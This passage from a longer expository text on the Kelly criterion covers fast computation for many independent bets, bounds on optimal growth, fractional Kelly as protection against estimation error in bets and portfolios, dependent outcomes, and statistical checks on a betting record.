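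Tepelyan and Lam found a faster method for independent bets that lose the whole stake or win a fixed amount. They start from an identity for the logarithm:

ln x = ∫ (e^(−t) − e^(−tx)) / t dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Both sides are zero at x = 1, and both have slope 1/x. Now let X be wealth after the round as a multiple of wealth before it. If f_0 is the share kept in cash and a win on bet i pays back c_i in total, X is f_0 plus the c_i of every winning bet. Taking expected values gives

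E[ln X] = ∫ (e^(−t) − E[e^(−tX)]) / t dt

Because the bets are independent, the expected value inside the integral is a product with one factor per bet:

E[e^(−tX)] = e^(−t f_0) × (q_1 + p_1 e^(−t c_1)) × … × (q_N + p_N e^(−t c_N))

A computer therefore has to calculate only N factors at each value of t, instead of going through 2^N outcomes, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of bets.

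The integral is hard to compute when the bettor keeps very little cash, as with the ten coins, because the outcome in which every bet loses contributes a term that fades only when t is as large as 1/f_0. Tepelyan and Lam calculate this term exactly, integrate the rest, and space the values of t to cover both very small and very large numbers.

Tests of the method used artificial bets like those in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. The bettor's probabilities differed from the market's by random amounts drawn in 12 ways, with 1,000 sets of bets for each. On sets of ten bets, which a computer can also solve directly, the largest relative error in the best growth rate was about four in ten million.

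### Solving part of the problem

Tepelyan and Lam also show how to bracket the best growth rate by solving a smaller problem. For a lower bound, they use the best growth rate from n of the N bets, which is always achievable by ignoring the rest. One version adds bets one at a time, trying every remaining bet at each step. A quicker version takes the n bets with the highest individual growth rates. On sets of ten bets, the two versions gave practically identical results.

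An upper bound comes from ranking the bets by expected return and replacing the nth with a riskless bond that has the same expected return. This replacement can only help the bettor. Every bet ranked below the bond is then pointless, since it carries risk and has no higher expected return. That leaves the bond and the n − 1 bets ranked above it.

With ten 60% coins, for example, the best five give a lower bound of 0.092 on the maximum growth rate. Each coin has an expected return of 20%, so a bond paying 20% gives an upper bound of ln 1.2, or 0.182. The true maximum is 0.143. The bounds are usually tighter when a few bets are much better than the rest.

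For sets of 20 to 200 bets, Tepelyan and Lam studied how quickly the bounds converge. Let x = n/N be the share of bets in the smaller problem and y the lower bound divided by the upper. A single S-shaped family of curves fitted almost perfectly:

y ≈ [1 + Q((1 − x)/x)^B]^(−1/v)

The constants Q, B and v depend on the bets, but a simple statistical model could predict them from N and a few summaries of how the bettor's probabilities differed from the market's. On sets of bets not used to fit the model, its typical error in y was about 7% for 20 bets and under 1% for 200. A bettor could therefore estimate in advance how many bets to include for a given accuracy.

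These results apply only to independent bets. The product formula fails without independence. The upper bound fails too, because a bet with a poor expected return may still be worth holding as a hedge, like horse B. Tepelyan and Lam leave correlated bets to future work. They also note that the best stakes on a large set of bets tend to use nearly all the bettor's money, and suggest testing whether capping the total stake would change how the bettor should divide it among the bets.

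## When the odds are estimated or the bets depend on one another

A bettor who believes that a coin wins 65% of the time stakes 30% of their wealth on each toss and expects growth of 0.046. If the coin really wins 55% of the time, the growth rate is

0.55 ln 1.3 + 0.45 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.016

and typical wealth halves every 43 tosses. The coin is still favourable, and a 10% stake would have given growth of 0.005.

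### What a wrong probability costs

On an even-money bet, a Kelly bettor who acts on an estimate p̂ (with q̂ = 1 − p̂) multiplies wealth by 2p̂ after a win and 2q̂ after a loss. With the true probabilities the multiples would be 2p and 2q, so the error lowers growth by

p ln(p/p̂) + q ln(q/q̂) ≈ (p̂ − p)² / (2pq)

Now suppose that p̂ is the share of wins in n past tosses. Its average squared error is pq/n. Substituting this into the formula cancels p and q, and the average loss of growth per bet is about

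1/(2n)

The 60% coin offers growth of 0.020 at best. A bettor who estimates the win probability from 25 tosses therefore loses all of that growth on average. With 100 tosses the loss is a quarter, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5%. The approximation ignores the rare case where all n past tosses were wins. In that case p̂ is 1 and the bettor stakes everything, so the exact average loss is infinite. The chance of 25 wins in 25 tosses of this coin is about one in 350,000.

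The same formula applies to shares. If an investor knows the volatility but estimates the drift from T years of prices, their annual growth rate falls by 1/(2T) on average. With Thorp's figures for the S&P 500, the best possible growth above interest is 5.6% a year, and estimating the drift from 20 years of prices reduces it by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Daily prices give no better an estimate than yearly ones, because the average log return over the period depends only on the first and last prices.

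A bettor can also choose the side with a positive edge and still lose money over repeated bets by staking too much. Uhrín and colleagues give an example in which a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the bookmaker estimates 65% and the bettor 55%. After a 5% margin, the bookmaker pays about 2.71 times the stake on tails. The true edge on tails is about 8.6%, but the bettor thinks it is 22%. The bettor's Kelly stake is therefore 12.9% of wealth when it should be 5%, and growth is −0.003 per bet.

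### Updating the estimate

A Bayesian bettor assigns a probability to each plausible value of p (the prior) and revises those probabilities after every toss (the posterior). Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion*, proved that a bettor with logarithmic utility should stake a fraction that is a linear function of the posterior mean return. On an even-money coin, that fraction equals the posterior mean edge. Only the average of p matters, as it does when the odds vary unseen from bet to bet. The bettor sees every toss whatever the stake, so there is no reason to bet more to learn.

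A convenient prior for the coin works like a record of a imaginary wins and a imaginary losses. After S wins in n real tosses, the posterior mean of p is (S + a)/(n + 2a), and the stake is

[n/(n + 2a)] × (2S/n − 1)

The second factor is the stake calculated from the raw record alone. With a = 1, which makes all values of p equally likely at the start, 60 wins in 100 tosses give a stake of 19.6%. With a = 50, which assumes that p is probably within about five percentage points of one half, the same record gives a stake of 10%.

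Learning while betting is expensive at first. Suppose a bettor with a = 1 starts with $100 and no record, and bets on tails whenever the posterior favours it. After 100 tosses with 60 wins, in any order, this bettor has $91. A Kelly bettor who knew the coin's bias would have $749, and a bettor with a = 50 would have $193. The first bettor's shortfall in log wealth relative to the Kelly bettor grows only like half the logarithm of the number of tosses, as summing the losses of 1/(2n) suggests. After 1,000 tosses with 600 wins, the first bettor's log wealth has grown by about 16.9, compared with 20.1 for the Kelly bettor.

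### Shrinking the stake

A simpler remedy is to calculate the Kelly stake from the raw record and bet only a share c of it. Let m be the true edge and σ the standard error of the estimated edge. The share that gives the highest average growth is about

c = m² / (m² + σ²)

The table applies this to the 60% coin, for a bettor who also backs tails when the record points that way.

| Past tosses | Average growth, full stake | Best share of the stake | Average growth at that share |
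|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0001 | 51% | 0.0099 |
| 50 | 0.0101 | 68% | 0.0134 |
| 100 | 0.0151 | 81% | 0.0161 |
| 1,000 | 0.0196 | 98% | 0.0196 |

The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the same rule as 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the edge divided by its standard deviation. The rule comes from Baker and McHale's *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (2013), which found that shrunken stakes beat raw Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis bets. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* recomputed their example of an even-money bet with p = 0.7. The best stake is about half Kelly when the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.2, and nearly full Kelly when it is 0.05. *Kelly Betting on Horse Races with Uncertainty in Probability Estimates* also reports better returns on simulated data after allowing for estimation error.

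But c depends on the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know. If the bettor uses the estimated edge instead, the stake shrinks least after a lucky record, when shrinking matters most. With 25 tosses of the 60% coin, the best c is 51%, but the estimated edge gives 86% after 18 wins and 4% after 13.

A bettor can also use the bookmaker's odds to choose the share. If a losing bet takes the whole stake and p_0 is the chance of winning at which the bet breaks even, the Kelly fraction is (p − p_0)/(1 − p_0). Morse shows that replacing p with the weighted average cp + (1 − c)p_0 multiplies this fraction by exactly c. A half Kelly bettor therefore acts like a full Kelly bettor who gives the bookmaker's opinion the same weight as their own. In the opening example, averaging 65% with 50% gives 57.5%, which lowers the stake to 15% and raises growth from −0.016 to 0.004.

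According to *Never Go Full Kelly*, bettors should weight their own estimate and the market's in inverse proportion to their variances when the errors in the two are independent. Real bettors and bookmakers share much of their information, which makes the right weights harder to find. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of long-run decision-making, describes how the professional gambler Benter combined his model's probabilities for Hong Kong horse races with those implied by the public's bets, then staked a fraction of Kelly as further protection against estimation error.

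### Does uncertainty alone justify a smaller stake?

*Never Go Full Kelly* claims that full Kelly is never optimal when there is any uncertainty about p. A commenter on the post objected that a bettor with logarithmic utility should stake the full Kelly fraction for their best estimate, however unsure of it they are. Baker and McHale fix the true p and average growth over the estimates a bettor might have made, while the commenter fixes the estimate and averages over the possible values of p.

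For a bettor with logarithmic utility, the commenter is right if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that bets given a 60% chance win 60% of the time. A raw frequency usually isn't calibrated. If the biases of many coins follow the prior with a = 50, the coins that have won 60 of 100 tosses have an average winning chance of 55%. Staking 20% of wealth on such a coin is therefore too much. A bettor who uses the posterior mean has already reduced the stake and shouldn't reduce it again.

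Uncertainty about p adds to the risk even for a calibrated bettor, because the same error affects every bet. Suppose p is about normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the bettor stakes 20% throughout. There is a 16% chance that p is below 55%, in which case wealth shrinks in the long run. Over 100 tosses, uncertainty about p adds about as much to the spread of log wealth as luck does. A bettor who dislikes that spread has a reason to stake less, and one who keeps updating the estimate of p will eventually correct the error.

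Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018) found that the recommended fraction varies markedly with how the bettor measures the loss from a wrong stake, though it was below the original Kelly fraction in every case they studied. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, take a more cautious approach and maximise growth under the worst probabilities in a chosen set. If a bettor estimates a 60% chance of winning an even-money coin toss, and the chances of winning and losing could each be wrong by up to a tenth of their value, the worst case is a 44% chance of losing, and the bettor stakes 12% of their wealth. If the set includes a fair coin, the bettor stakes nothing.

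### Why portfolios need more shrinking

Estimation errors add up when an investor holds many assets. Even if the covariances are known, estimating N mean returns from T years of prices reduces growth by an average of N/(2T) a year. With 25 shares and ten years of prices, the reduction is 1.25 a year, far more than an ordinary set of shares could earn.

*Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) showed that a fractional Kelly portfolio is identical to a full Kelly portfolio calculated after moving every estimated mean return towards the riskless rate. Rising and Wyner chose how far to move the means by minimising the average squared error, which for a single asset gives the same c as before. Their simplified formula works only for long records. With Thorp's figures for the S&P 500 and nine years of prices, it moves the mean all the way to the riskless rate,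 while the full formula moves it halfway.

Rising and Wyner ran 1,000 trials, each with 25 randomly chosen shares. Using shrunken means and an estimated covariance matrix lost much less growth than using raw means and the true covariance matrix. They conclude that fractional Kelly works because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk. The trials show that errors in the means matter most, but a smaller stake also lowers the risk of large losses, even when the estimates are perfect.

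Estimating the covariances creates a further problem. Han, Yu and Mathew (2019), in *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios*, proved that putting estimates straight into the Kelly formula gives biased positions, and Hakobyan and Lototsky note that the bias is upwards when log returns are normal. The formula multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is like dividing by a variance. Dividing by a variance that is too small raises a position by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. By a standard result for normal returns, T observations of N assets inflate the average position by a factor of

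(T − 1)/(T − N − 2)

Positions estimated from 60 monthly returns are on average 23% too large for ten shares and 79% too large for 25. Han and colleagues derive one estimator that removes this bias and another that minimises the expected loss of growth, and both amount to fractional Kelly.

In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) add an option to the portfolio rather than simply shrinking it. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on a share's later price. In a model where the share price has two possible moves, they use it to build growth-optimal portfolios that are less vulnerable to estimation error.

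### A test on three sports

Uhrín and colleagues compared staking rules on Korean horse races, American professional basketball and football matches from around the world. For each sport, a statistical model supplied the bettor's probabilities. The researchers tuned each adjustable rule on one part of the data, choosing the setting with the highest median wealth among those whose worst 5% of results were acceptable. They then tested each rule on the remaining data in 1,000 runs, reshuffling the matches and leaving out a random 10% each time.

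The median rows of the table show final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth.

| | Horse racing | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races or matches | 2,700 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Accuracy of the bettor's model | 51.2% | 68% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy of the odds | 50.3% | 70% | 53.7% |
| Average margin | 20% | 3.8% | 3% |
| Median, full Kelly | 4.11 | 0.000009 | 0.000000002 |
| Median, fractional Kelly | 3.39 | 2.40 | 10.05 |
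| Median, Kelly with a limit on losses | 3.30 | 2.21 | 10.25 |
| Median, worst-case rule | 2.97 | 1.39 | 6.20 |
| Full Kelly runs ending in ruin | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |

Full Kelly did best only in horse racing, where the model was more accurate than the odds. In the other two sports, it ruined the bettor in every run, while tuned fractional Kelly made a profit with the same predictions. A model that is worse than the market overall can still contain information the market has missed. Fractional Kelly is equivalent to moving the bettor's probabilities towards the odds and then betting full Kelly, though only approximately when the bookmaker takes a margin.

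The researchers counted only a fall below 0.01% of starting wealth as ruin. No fractional Kelly run fell that far, but one in horse racing fell to 0.3%. The worst-case rule earned the least of the three modified Kelly rules in each sport and had the mildest losses. Wealth under it never fell below 8% of the starting amount.

The results for horse racing are probably better than a real bettor would get, because the test used the final odds, which depend on everyone's bets and which no bettor knows in advance. The 1,000 runs also reuse the same matches, so they provide little evidence of how the tuned fractions would perform in later seasons.

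### When one result affects the next

Hakobyan and Lototsky drop the assumption of independence by making the bettor's chance of winning each toss depend on the previous result. The chance is 17/24 (71%) after a win and 7/8 after a loss. In the long run the bettor wins 3/4 of the tosses, since 3/4 × 17/24 + 1/4 × 7/8 = 3/4.

A law of large numbers still holds for this sequence, and a bettor who always stakes the same fraction should stake 0.5. Growth is 0.131, just as with an independent 75% coin. The spread is smaller, because a loss is usually followed by a win. If ρ is the correlation between successive results, dependence multiplies the long-run log-variance by

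(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is −1/6 and the factor is 5/7. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of log wealth is 4.0 instead of 4.8. To get the same ratio of growth to standard deviation from an independent coin, the bettor would have to cut the stake to about 0.42, which lowers growth by 3%. Hakobyan and Lototsky report a 25% loss of growth for a similar cut, apparently by mistake. They also prove that when many small, dependent returns approach continuous trading, dependence changes the size of the noise but not the growth rate or the best constant fraction.

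A bettor who reacts to the last result can do better. The Kelly stake is 2 × 17/24 − 1 = 0.417 after a win and 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 0.75 after a loss. Growth is 0.0895 on tosses that follow a win and 0.316 on those that follow a loss, so the average is

0.75 × 0.0895 + 0.25 × 0.316 ≈ 0.146

The last result is a free tip about the next one. The extra growth of 0.015 is the mutual information between them.

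Streaks, by contrast, widen the spread. Suppose a coin wins 70% of the time after a win and 45% after a loss, so that it wins 60% of the time overall. With a constant stake of 20%, growth is still 0.0201, but the log-variance is two thirds higher than with independent tosses. By the normal approximation, the chance of being behind after 100 tosses rises from 16% to 22%.

A bettor who knows about these streaks can raise growth to 0.049 by staking 40% of wealth after a win and nothing after a loss. If the streaks in the record were due to chance and each toss has an independent 60% chance of winning, the same stakes give growth of −0.0015.

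### Checking a betting record

To test calibration, the bettor can add up the estimated probabilities of all the bets placed and compare the total with the number of wins. For independent bets, the variance of the number of wins is the sum of p̂(1 − p̂). If 400 bets each had an estimated chance of 58%, the bettor should expect 232 wins, with a standard deviation of 9.9, so 212 wins would be about two standard deviations too low. The test should use only bets that were placed, because people bet when their estimate looks better than the odds, and those bets tend to include their most overoptimistic estimates.

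Calibration alone doesn't make a profit. As *Never Go Full Kelly* points out, someone who gives every match a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated and still have no reason to bet.

For even-money bets, the record also suggests how much to shrink the stakes. Let e_i be the estimated edge on bet i and r_i the result, +1 or −1. Staking k e_i on every bet would have given log growth of about Σ(k e_i r_i − k² e_i²/2), which is largest at

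k = Σ e_i r_i / Σ e_i²

This answers, for one bettor, a question raised in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) about whether people could do better by adjusting their probabilities if they knew how accurate those usually are. Suppose the bettor placed 1,000 bets, each with an estimated edge of 10%, and made 4% per unit staked. Then k is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the record is compatible with anything from no edge to the full 10%.

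Counting runs, which are unbroken strings of wins or losses, can detect dependence. If W wins and L losses come in random order, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2WL/(W + L). For 60 wins and 40 losses this is 49, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Far fewer runs suggest streaks, and far more suggest alternation. Hakobyan and Lototsky's coin would produce about 44 runs in 100 tosses, while an independent 75% coin would produce 38.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. That difference is easy to miss in 100 tosses, but in 400 it grows to more than three standard deviations. When estimated chances vary between bets, the bettor can instead check whether results above the estimate tend to follow one another.

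An edge may also fade as bookmakers improve or other bettors copy the method. Comparing the win rates in the earlier and later halves of a record is a simple but weak check. If the win rate falls from 55% to 50%, each half needs about 800 bets before the drop is two standard errors. An estimate based only on recent bets responds faster to a real decline but is noisier.

Detecting a small edge takes many bets. A test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an edge in a fair coin and an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of m needs about 6.2/m² even-money bets.

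| Chance of winning | Edge | Bets needed to detect it | Bets to double at the Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 150 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 620 | 138 |
| 53% | 0.06 | 1,700 | 385 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 | 3,466 |

A Kelly bettor who knew the edge from the start would typically have multiplied their money more than twentyfold by the time the test was likely to detect it. Waiting for proof means missing that growth, so a small stake based on a cautious prior is usually a better compromise.

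For other payoffs, the number of bets needed to detect an edge is about 6.2 times the variance of the return divided by the squared edge. Ziemba's 5-to-1 bet has the same 14% edge as his even-money bet, but detecting it takes around 1,700 bets instead of about 310. With Thorp's figures for the S&P 500, it would take about 56 years of prices to detect that shares beat interest.

These figures apply to a single method chosen in advance. If a bettor tries 20 worthless systems, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test, so the bettor should use new bets to check any system that passes before staking much on it.
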